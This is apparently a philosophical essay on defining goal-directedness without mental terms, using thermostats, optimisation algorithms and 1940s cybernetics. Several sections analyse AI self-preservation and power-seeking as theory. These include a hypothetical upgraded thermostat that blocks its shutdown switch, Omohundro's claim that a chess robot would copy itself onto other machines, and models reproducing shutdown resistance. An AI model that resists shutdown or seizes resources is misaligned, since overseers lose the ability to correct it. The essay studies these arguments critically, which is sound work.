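# Motivation as goal: defining goal-directedness for thermostats and optimisation algorithms without mental terms

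## The claim, the thermostat and what a definition has to do

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is directed towards an outcome, or a set of outcomes, which is its goal. Almost everyone would say that a falcon chasing a pigeon is goal-directed. A heat-seeking missile following a plane through a turn looks much the same from outside, and so, in a simpler way, does a thermostat keeping a house at 70°F. Engineers and philosophers have been trying since the 1940s to say what such things have in common, starting with a 1943 proposal that the answer is feedback. The difficulty is in defining "directed", since a river ends up in the sea but few people would call the sea its goal.

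Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) inherited the problem, and some of them added a word to it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on what very intelligent machines might pursue, uses "motivation" and "final goal" more or less interchangeably, and offers "optimization process" as a more neutral name for a machine that may have nothing like human beliefs or desires. Pushed to its limit, this way of talking becomes a claim with three parts:

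1. "Motivation" means "goal" and nothing more.
2. Any optimisation process has a goal, with or without a mind. (An optimisation process is anything, computed or physical, that tends to bring about outcomes ranking high by some measure.)
3. What a system does is enough to define its having a goal, so the definition need not mention minds at all.

Someone could accept that a thermostat has a goal and still insist that a motivation involves a need or a feeling. Someone else could accept that every optimisation process has a goal but think we can only find out which goal by looking inside the process. Still, the claim depends mostly on how "goal" is defined. Without a definition, nobody can check whether every optimisation process has a goal, and it is premature to argue over whether "motivation" is a good word until it is clear what the word would refer to.

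### Doing without mental terms

Mental terms are words such as "want", "believe" and "intend", which seem to imply a mind. One reason to avoid them is that they can imply more than the evidence shows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, discusses a paper whose title states that language models often "know" when someone is evaluating them. The experimenters had shown models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, and the models answered better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The experiment had not tested what the word "know" implied. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly rules out inferring a mind, human-like or otherwise,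 from observed performance without adequate evidence.

Defining "goal" without reference to minds also has a practical use. People disagree about whether any AI system has a mind, and may do so for a long time, but with such a definition they can at least agree on which outcome a given system is pushing towards.

Summerfield and colleagues list goals, along with beliefs and preferences, among the things that mentalistic language implies, and the usual definitions of "goal" do rely on desire. *Where do goals come from?* (2014), a paper on how machines might acquire goals, starts from a dictionary's "aim or desired result" and arrives at a set of world states that an agent "desires to achieve". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired world state or a set of them. This does little harm in their paper, which is mostly about how people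 and groups keep control of what they care about, but it doesn't help with a thermostat. Whether a thermostat desires anything is a harder question than whether it has a goal. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of the field's vocabulary, documents other cases where one mental notion is defined by means of another.

### How a thermostat works

The simplest kind of thermostat contains a bimetal strip, two thin pieces of different metal welded together. The metals expand and contract by different amounts, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes an electrical contact, which switches on the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contact opens and the heater goes off. No part of the device has to store the temperature as a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *The Road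 to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the thermostat there as one of the simplest mechanisms they are willing to call "wantlike".

Control engineers call the temperature on the dial the set point. A disturbance is an outside change that would move the room temperature if the heater did not respond; the course notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* mention doors opening and closing, the weather and the number of people in the house. In negative feedback, the gap between the reading and the set point drives action that shrinks the gap, and "negative" means only that the action opposes the gap.

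Some numbers will be useful later. Suppose a house loses each hour one tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the heater, while it is on, adds 10°F an hour. With 70°F inside and 30°F outside, the house loses 4°F an hour, so the heater has to run 40% of the time. At 0°F outside the loss is 7°F an hour and the heater runs 70% of the time. In general:

share of time on = (70 − outdoor temperature) / 100

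This reaches 100% at −30°F. In colder weather, the heater runs constantly and the room still falls below 70°F. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, states the same limit as a design rule that the furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day.

Real thermostats turn the heater on slightly below the set point and off slightly above it. Otherwise, as the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains, noise in the reading would keep turning the heater on and off whenever the temperature was close to the set point. If this thermostat switches at 69°F and 71°F, then on the 30°F day the heater is on for about 20 minutes and off for about 30, so it still runs about 40% of the time.

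A timer could replace the thermostat and run the heater for 40% of every hour, whatever the temperature. Engineers call this open-loop control because the controller receives no measurement of the result.

| Outdoors | Thermostat: heater on | Thermostat: room settles near | Timer: room settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°F | 20% | 70°F | 90°F |
| 30°F | 40% | 70°F | 70°F |
| 0°F | 70% | 70°F | 40°F |
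| −30°F | 100% | 70°F | 10°F |
| −50°F | 100% | 50°F | −10°F |

On a 30°F day, nobody could tell the two houses apart by their room temperature. When the weather changes, only the house with the thermostat stays at a steady temperature, and its fuel use varies. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this could mislead a scientist who studied such a house through statistics alone. The scientist would find that cold weather has no visible effect on the indoor temperature, and might conclude from a winter's records that burning gas has no effect either.

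The thermostat does not predict, search through possible actions, or learn. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F, so the heater keeps running. In the house above, on a 30°F day, the room would climb towards 130°F.

### Optimisation algorithms, policies and utility functions

An optimisation algorithm is a program that repeatedly improves a guess. To shorten a delivery route with fifty stops, for example, the program puts the stops in a random order, swaps two of them, measures the new route and keeps the swap if the route got shorter. After many thousands of rounds the route is short, though perhaps not the shortest possible. The program has no sensor in the outside world and no set point, since nobody specified a length to reach. Like the thermostat, though, it goes from very different starting points to endings that are alike in one respect.

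A policy is a rule that gives the system's action for each situation or history it may meet. *Goal-Directedness*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes simple learning agents whose policy maps the present state directly to an action. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), the policy maps everything that has happened so far, together with a goal, to the next action. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on below 69°F, turn it off above 71°F, and leave it as it is in between. This policy uses some history, because the right action at 70°F depends on whether the heater was already on. The policy contains no reference to a goal. The LessWrong entry calls goal-directedness "implicit" when a system has no internal representation of a goal but its policy still makes the environment converge on certain states.

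A utility function gives each outcome or history a number, and those that rank higher get higher numbers. Textbooks usually say "preferred", which is a mental term, but the ranking can be defined without it. For the thermostat, one candidate is minus the distance from 70°F, so 70°F scores 0 and 65°F scores −5. For the route program, one candidate is minus the length of the route.

Every policy maximises some utility function, so we can't define having a goal as maximising a utility function. For any policy, someone can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the policy does and 0 to everything else. A rock lying in a field, for example, maximises the utility function that rewards lying in the field. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes in a footnote that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid this problem.

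### The requirements

A definition that could support the three-part claim would have to do six things:

- use no mental terms, including ones smuggled in through words like "desired";
- cover thermostats and optimisation algorithms;
- exclude something;
- allow a system to miss its goal;
- settle which goal the system has;
- help to predict what the system will do.

Much of this list summarises the problems that Tugby (2024) describes in *The property of goal-directedness*, a philosophical paper on eighty years of attempts to define goals by behaviour.

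A definition that identifies a system's goal with the result it produces will often be wrong, because systems often miss their goals. When it is −50°F outside, the room settles at 50°F, which is not the temperature set on the dial. The Pearson textbook works through a cruise control that always falls about 1% short, so at a setting of 65 mph the car holds roughly 64.4 mph on a level road. Engineers often correct for this by entering a slightly higher setting, but then the stored number isn't the desired speed either. Tugby also mentions machines that overshoot their target every time.

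Once failed attempts count as goal-directed, though, behaviour becomes a poorer guide to which goal a system has. Tugby borrows a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a bird about as well as that of catching a mouse. Similarly, the Pearson textbook describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone in the study freezes. The thermostat's goal could be a house at 68°F, air at 68°F around the device, or just a certain curve in a strip of metal. The owner could easily say which, but relying on what the owner or designer intended puts a mental term back into the definition. It can also give the wrong answer, since a weapon may home in on people its designer never meant it to hit.

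Requiring that a goal help us predict behaviour makes the definition useful. Someone who knows that the thermostat's goal is 70°F, but nothing about its strips or contacts, can predict that opening a window will make the heater run more. If the open window doubles the rate of heat loss on the 30°F day, the heater runs 80% of the time instead of 40%, and the room stays at the same temperature. The utility function that rewards whatever the system does can't be used to predict anything, because nobody can write it down until the system has acted.

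That leaves coverage and exclusion, which are in tension. Covering the thermostat is already controversial. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat is not an agent because it has a set point "and little else", and it compares temperatures without weighing what they matter for. But something might fail this test for agency and still have a goal. As for exclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares rule out an ordinary rock rolling downhill, but they would start to speak of wanting if the rock kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines.

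A definition that counts the thermostat as goal-directed can't require planning, learning or a stored number. But when the heater in the same house is broken on a 30°F day, the indoor temperature closes a tenth of its gap with the outdoors each hour. If someone lights a fire for an evening, the house afterwards cools back towards 30°F. The gap drives a change that shrinks the gap, which nearly fits the description of negative feedback given above, with the outdoor temperature as the set point. If that is enough for a goal, then the house and a cooling cup of coffee both have goals.

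Requiring a separate sensor that controls a power supply would exclude the house and the coffee, but it would also exclude the route program, which neither senses nor powers anything. Requiring a search through alternatives instead would include the route program but exclude the thermostat. Search may also be the wrong requirement. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on the same question, gives the example of an agent that searches through its possible actions and picks ones beginning with the letter "A".

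## What the definition is for: "motivation" in arguments about AI

How broad the definition should be depends partly on what people want to do with it. Writers on AI safety mostly want to predict what a very capable machine will do when they know which outcome it pushes towards and almost nothing else about it. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the best-known framework for this. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, calls it the only framework available for such predictions, though a tentative one.

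### Motivation without human drives

Bostrom starts by warning that people are apt to read human passions into clever machines, just as they say that their car didn't want to start. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Because an alien would have evolved, we could at least guess that it cares about food, injury or its offspring. A machine need not care about any of these, and its only fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

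This leads to the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom again uses "motivation" to mean only "final goal", and "intelligence" to mean only something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

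Bostrom kept these notions thin so that his thesis would not depend on the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Hume's view would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths, and that believing them would be enough to make it behave well. If Hume was wrong, one fallback is that a machine could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. Another is that a machine could be so alien that nothing inside it worked like a belief or a desire. Bostrom uses the term "optimization process" for this last case, and still describes such a machine as "motivated" to pursue a final goal. This is close to the three-part claim but weaker, because it allows that some very intelligent optimisation process might have a motivation without beliefs or desires, and leaves open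 whether every optimisation process has one.

Bostrom also suggests that, to count as a motivation, something may need to be "functionally integrated" with the agent's decision processes. A list of goals in a file that the program never reads would fail this condition. The thermostat passes, since turning the dial changes the temperature at which the contact closes. The utility function that someone writes for a rock fails, since the rock would lie in the field whatever anyone wrote. The condition seems sensible for both mechanical and mental systems, but it concerns how a system works inside, whereas the three-part claim was supposed to need only behaviour.

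In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong chose the term "final goals" to avoid the human associations of words like "ethics". He also thought "efficiency" was a better term than "intelligence" because it has fewer connotations. The thesis is trivially true of a program that maximises whatever utility function its designers write into it, because they could have written a different one. But neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no utility function written into them, and any utility function ascribed to them is at most somebody's summary of preferences that exist in another form. Armstrong therefore needed a notion of "goal" that also covers these systems, and a footnote gives an informal one based on where a system ends up from different starting points.

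Häggström (2021) draws the firmest link between goals and behaviour, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon, in a critique of the standard argument for AI risk, had suggested that a superintelligent machine might revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones. Häggström dismisses this as a contradiction, because a machine's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a machine that maximises paperclips couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that switching would show that its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a better goal.

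This is consistent, but if any change of course reveals a longer goal that was there all along, the goal is no more useful for prediction than a utility function that rewards whatever the machine does. Häggström has a better argument that doesn't depend on the definition. A machine deciding whether to switch goals must compare the options by its current goal, and switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips. But that argument only covers machines that compare futures. A thermostat doesn't compare futures, and it does nothing to stop someone from turning its dial from 70°F to 60°F.

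In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to share certain tendencies, including keeping their goals, improving themselves, protecting themselves from harm and acquiring resources. Omohundro called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom found the word short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps with many human goals. A feeling like this tug is central to what IAI's *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* describes as the intuitive theory of motivation.

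### From rocks to planners

Bostrom starts with a superintelligent machine and removes the human traits, while Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, start with rocks and add abilities until the behaviour looks like wanting.

Yudkowsky and Soares's next step up from the thermostat is the golden digger wasp. The wasp kills a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it near the entrance while she inspects the inside, and then comes out and pulls it in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. But in a different colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight inside. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this second wasp more purposeful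 because she behaved as though she had learned that her policy was failing. They admit that nobody can confirm this from a wasp's neurons, and that she may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, "wantlike" comes in degrees, and systems higher on the scale can get past a wider range of obstacles. The thermostat is near the bottom. A beaver is further up, and they speculate that it may be able to picture what more twigs would do to a leaking dam. A driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can make one journey, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan new ones.

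They also warn against confusing a machine's goal with its maker's. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, wanted scientific fame and promotions, but Deep Blue only searched through chess moves. Similarly, the engineer who designs a thermostat predicts what will happen when the heater comes on, but the thermostat contains no such prediction.

### Having a goal without having drives

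*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a very short version of the argument for self-protection. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are turned off, you should try to stay on.

The same reasoning ought to apply to a thermostat whose goal, in the broad sense, is a room at 70°F, but the thermostat only opens and closes one contact. It doesn't guard its switch or try to get another heater, though both would serve the goal. If someone switches it off for ten hours on a 30°F day, the room in the example house cools to about 44°F. On the −50°F day, when one heater can't keep up, two heaters of the same size would only have to run 60% of the time to hold 70°F.

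Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's version of the argument treats as one. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that some things, such as survival and resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Survival and resources would help to realise the thermostat's goal, but the thermostat pursues neither. This refutes any direct inference from having a goal, in the broad sense, to self-protection, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, who was writing about intelligent agents.

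The argument in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) has a similar gap. Fourie treats AI systems, like beds, as artefacts whose ends come from the people who make and use them, and uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that certain conditions have to hold if an end is to come about. When an AI system pursues an end over a long period in a particular environment, some enabling conditions become necessary, and Fourie takes this to explain why such systems tend to seek them. But a thermostat needs electricity all winter and has no tendency to obtain it. Something in the system has to make it act to meet the need, and we can see what by upgrading the thermostat one part at a time.

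The thermostat would need a model of the world that includes itself. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the drives, similarly assumes a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". Suppose we give the thermostat a weather forecast and a simulation of the house, so that it can start heating before a cold night. It now makes predictions about walls and air. But if the simulation leaves out the thermostat's own switch, a hand reaching for the switch won't change any of those predictions.

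Adding the switch to the simulation isn't enough either if the program only compares heating schedules, because no heating schedule can stop a hand from reaching the switch. Unlike the bimetal strip, the program has what *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, calls a "motivation system", which is whatever part of an agent scores the actions it is considering against its goals. But it would have to search over other actions too, such as locking its cover, sending messages or ordering parts. It could then arrive at "get a second heater" as a goal of its own. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book by the AI researcher Pei Wang, calls such goals derivative, because the system produces them from goals that came from outside.

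The goal also has to concern outcomes beyond the immediate task. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the upgraded thermostat scores an action by the room temperature one minute later, then on a 30°F day a shutdown lowers that temperature by less than a tenth of a degree. If it scores the whole winter, a shutdown can lower the score a great deal. The robot in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) has a utility function that rewards winning as many games of chess as possible, so all its future games count. A robot that scores only the current game would have much less reason to prevent someone from unplugging it afterwards.

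Even if all of this holds, the system may have other goals that count against protecting itself. Thorstad says that money would help him with many things, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies this to self-preservation, arguing that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. To know whether it does, we need to know what all the goals are and how much weight each one has.

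The weights can be harder to set than they look. Suppose the upgraded thermostat loses one point per hour for each degree below 70°F, and 200 points for blocking its switch. A ten-hour shutdown on a 30°F day would lose it about 150 points, so the program doesn't block the switch. A two-day shutdown would lose it about 1,500 points, so the program does block it. Designers who tested it only overnight would think the penalty was large enough.

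*AI prediction case study 5* examines Omohundro's argument as a forecast. It points out that Omohundro cited humans who want to improve their own minds as support, but that other humans don't want to, which ought to count against the argument. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, thought that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. The idea may not predict much, though, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give until we know something about its final goals. A second heater seems to add power if the goal is a warm house, but it is no use for an ice rink. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

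### The search-space objection

A more radical objection is that most of these upgrades are impossible for an optimisation algorithm, because its goal has no meaning outside the space that it searches. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post on the blog of a research project at Utrecht University, makes this argument about chess programs. A search space is the set of possibilities that the designers let an algorithm consider. A chess program with more computing power will look at more chess positions. It will not start looking for ways to threaten its opponent, because a threat isn't a chess move and the designers defined the program's goal only for chess. (The post's author doubts that the program has a goal at all, but grants it for the sake of argument.)

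The objection works well against the route program described earlier. Fifty stops can be visited in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders, and the program chooses only among those orders. Taking over another computer would speed up the search, but it isn't one of the program's options, and faster hardware wouldn't add it. In the *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro predicted that a chess robot, unless its designers were very careful, would try to break into other machines and copy itself. That is false of an ordinary chess program, however fast its hardware. Omohundro's argument avoids the objection only because it defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever "actions in the world" are most likely to accomplish its goal, which already assumes a wide choice of actions.

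The Responsible Intelligent Systems post concedes that an algorithm whose actions went beyond chess could be expected to find Omohundro's tactics. It gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, which might well kill its opponent if someone taught it chess. The author thinks that bringing in such systems begs the question. But people have since built systems whose actions have no clear boundary. A language model only produces text, but once someone connects it to a computer, some of that text consists of commands that copy files, send messages or spend money. Designers can't list everything that an agent with internet access might do, as they can list the legal moves in chess. So I would not expect the route program to resist a shutdown, but the search space gives no such assurance about an AI agent working online.

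Surprises also happen in narrower spaces. Thorstad mentions a system whose trainers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It learned to turn the red brick upright instead.

### Reasoning about a goal and acting on it

A system can have a wide choice of actions without having a long-term goal. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that AI systems don't have such goals by default. Arguments about instrumental convergence apply to systems that act on final goals, and a system can reason about a goal without acting on it. Drexler describes current AI as having "responsive agency", meaning that it applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one.

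Part of the case is that animals descend from ancestors that survived, whereas training selects parameters that do well on tasks and does not reward the system's own survival. This is a good reason not to expect a built-in survival instinct. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom and Omohundro, who derive self-preservation from other goals and never assumed such an instinct. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes the related complaint that people use "goal" both for the lasting drives of evolved creatures and for the narrow targets of programs. That is a fair warning, but a system could fall between the two. If its target lasted long enough and it were free enough in choosing its means, it would meet the conditions of the instrumental argument without any instinct or sense of self.

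Boudry also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which defends the vocabulary by saying that people inside the leading AI companies talk about AI motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". How useful it is depends on what they want to predict. Saying that the thermostat has a goal of 70°F helps to predict its fuel use, but not whether it will resist being switched off.

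Systems can also show something like a drive without having worked it out from a goal. Drexler notes that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want power and to go on living, and that they can reproduce the pattern when the context calls for it. Fourie allows that training, user inputs and infrastructure may combine by accident to produce behaviour that looks instrumental. So a model's resistance to shutdown doesn't by itself show that it has a long-term goal the shutdown would frustrate.

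Soares takes a different view from Drexler in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. To finish a long task with many steps in the real world, a system has to keep turning back towards its target as obstacles come up, and that is all Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense". The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome without wanting that outcome.

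I think both can be right about the same model, depending on what people attach to it. If someone asks it once how to keep a house at 70°F and only reads the answer, the temperature of the house doesn't change. If a program queries it every minute, carries out each answer and sends back the new temperature, the model and the program push the house towards 70°F and correct for open windows. Neither has to have the goal on its own, because the loop between them does what the bimetal strip did in the thermostat.

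## Defining a goal by feedback

The first well-known definition of purpose meant for both machines and animals was also based on a loop in which the result of each action steers the next. The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow set it out in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

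Teleology explains things by the ends they serve. By 1943 it had a poor reputation in science, chiefly because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to keep the idea of purpose without this backward causation. This is easy enough with a thermostat, because its contact closes in response to the room's current temperature.

### The classification of 1943

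Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object only from outside. Its output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes the object. They leave its internal structure to what they call functional study. They define behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. They admit that this definition is too broad to be useful, so they narrow it in steps.

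Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers but takes its energy from the air. A wall thermostat supplies none of the heat, so by itself it is passive, like the soaring bird. It counts as active only if we treat the heater and its fuel tank as parts of the same object. If the heater is electric and runs off the mains, the combined object might still be passive, because the input powers the output directly.

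Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation", in time or space, with another object or event. This definition fits a torpedo, which hits a ship, better than a thermostat, which stays in place and has to keep maintaining its final condition.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word only for negative feedback, in which an object's distance from a fairly specific goal controls what it does. Engineers also used it when part of a machine's output returns and adds to its input. A snake striking at a frog uses no negative feedback, because the strike is probably over before a nerve signal could get from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

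Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what Rosenblueth and colleagues call second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback, making it "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feed-back". A thermostat qualifies if we count the heater as part of it, and its error is the difference between the room temperature and the temperature set on the dial. An ordinary thermostat is not predictive, but one that used a weather forecast would be.

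Under this definition, a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. If a machine following a moving light overshoots badly, its correction may overshoot further in the other direction, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025), a thesis on the history of these ideas, quotes Wiener's recollection that he asked Rosenblueth whether any illness looked like an overshooting machine, and Rosenblueth immediately named "purpose tremor".

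A slow thermostat has a milder form of the same problem. If the heater in the example house responds half an hour late on a 30°F day, the room swings between about 67°F and 74°F instead of 69°F and 71°F. The swings don't keep growing, because the heater gives out the same heat however large the gap is.

### What the definition excludes

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject as untenable the common view that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels precisely so that their behaviour has no purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but it has no specific final condition "toward which the movement of the clock strives". People use guns for definite purposes, but hitting a target isn't part of how a gun works, and anyone can fire one at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because the torpedo itself does the seeking.

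The people who made the broad definition famous thought that some machines have purposes and many do not. They would have had no reason to accept the broadest version of the definition, on which every optimisation process has a goal.

Their argument for excluding the clock is weak, though the exclusion itself is sounder. A wind-up clock does reach a final condition when it stops. They explain why stopping isn't its goal with the word "strives", which is a mental term. Feedback provides a better reason, since nothing in the clock measures how far it is from stopping and corrects for the difference.

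The timer in the earlier example, which runs the heater for 40% of every hour, is harder to classify. It is a clock with a switch, so it should count as purposeless. But Rosenblueth and colleagues give, as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback, a machine that someone has set to hit a shining object although it can't sense light. Someone likewise set the timer to produce a temperature that it can't sense. Only the narrower "teleological" category clearly excludes the timer.

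The phrase "may be interpreted" makes the definition of purposeful behaviour vague. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that this vagueness leaves the definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they want to keep the concept because it is useful. To show that purpose is more than a matter of interpretation, they appeal to voluntary action. Someone who drinks from a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract or by how much. They call the purpose of such an act a physiological fact.

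Rosenblueth and colleagues say that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of acting voluntarily. That may well be true of people, but awareness is mental, so it is an odd basis for a definition that covers torpedoes. They could answer that this only explains where people got the concept, but then it can't also settle which machines we may interpret as having a goal.

### The exchange of 1950

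Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every definition in the essay. Some of the objections are minor. For example, if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a motionless milestone behaves whenever traffic passes it. This is correct, but it doesn't undermine the essay's account, because a milestone isn't active and the next step excludes it.

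A more serious objection is that any process with an end state could count as purposeful. Taylor pointed out that the essay never defines "correlation", and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a wall ends up in a definite relation to the wall, and someone could interpret the roll as directed to that result. Requiring active behaviour might exclude the boulder, but not a runaway lorry with its engine running. The objection succeeds against the definition of "purposeful", but it is much weaker against the definition of "teleological", because the lorry's distance from the wall doesn't affect how it moves.

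Taylor also asked how there could be feedback from a goal that does not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues had prompted the question by writing that "some signals from the goal are necessary". When the room is at 60°F, there is no 70°F room to send a signal. For the thermostat, we can fix this by saying instead that the signal comes from the room as it is, and that the device compares it with a setting that also exists now, in the position of the dial.

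The fix doesn't work so well for a prospector digging for gold in a hill that has none, or for a target-seeking torpedo fired into an empty sea. The torpedo has nothing to measure its distance from. A defender of the feedback definition can correctly say that the torpedo would steer if a ship appeared, but then its goal depends on what it would do and not on any feedback it is getting. So the objection still holds for searches, where the system can't measure how far it is from its target.

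Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, takes its epigraph from their reply. In the passage, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. If the man dodges left, either car turns left. This is a good argument for describing both cars in the same way, but it doesn't show that both have a purpose, since the example starts by giving the car "the clear purpose of running him down".

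The reply also broadened the definition. Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle pushed aside swings back to north, though it has no energy supply of its own. But if the needle counts as purposeful, it is hard to deny that the house with the broken heater does too, since it drifts back to the outdoor temperature.

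In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted one criticism, that his first paper had offered no positive account of purpose, and supplied one based on belief and desire. He used both words loosely. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This loose usage probably helps Rosenblueth and Wiener more than it helps Taylor, because if the way a man sits down is enough to credit him with a belief, someone could credit the mechanical car with a belief about where its victim is.

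Taylor added that the thesis was more than thirty years old. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat among the examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry started from a different definition, on which an action is purposeful if it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. A thermostat's bimetal strip doesn't meet this definition because it has no expectations.

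Taylor's remaining points are better. People don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. Rosenblueth and Wiener could hardly deny this, because they based the concept of purpose on awareness of voluntary action. The point suggests that, in people at least, behaviour is evidence of a purpose and not the purpose itself, which counts against the third part of the three-part claim.

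Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The 1943 definition is open to this objection because it measures error from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so somebody has to choose the purpose before any error can be measured.

Part of the remedy is in one of Taylor's own footnotes, which restates negative feedback without mentioning a goal. An object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose that behaviour. An engineer could then find the feedback first and work out the goal afterwards, as the state that the feedback restores. For the thermostat, the goal would be a certain temperature at the strip, regardless of what the owner wanted for the rest of the house.

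### Cutting the error signal

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that both sides had accepted the concept more or less on intuition. But the definition suggests a test, which is to find the signal that carries the error, cut it, and see whether control is lost.

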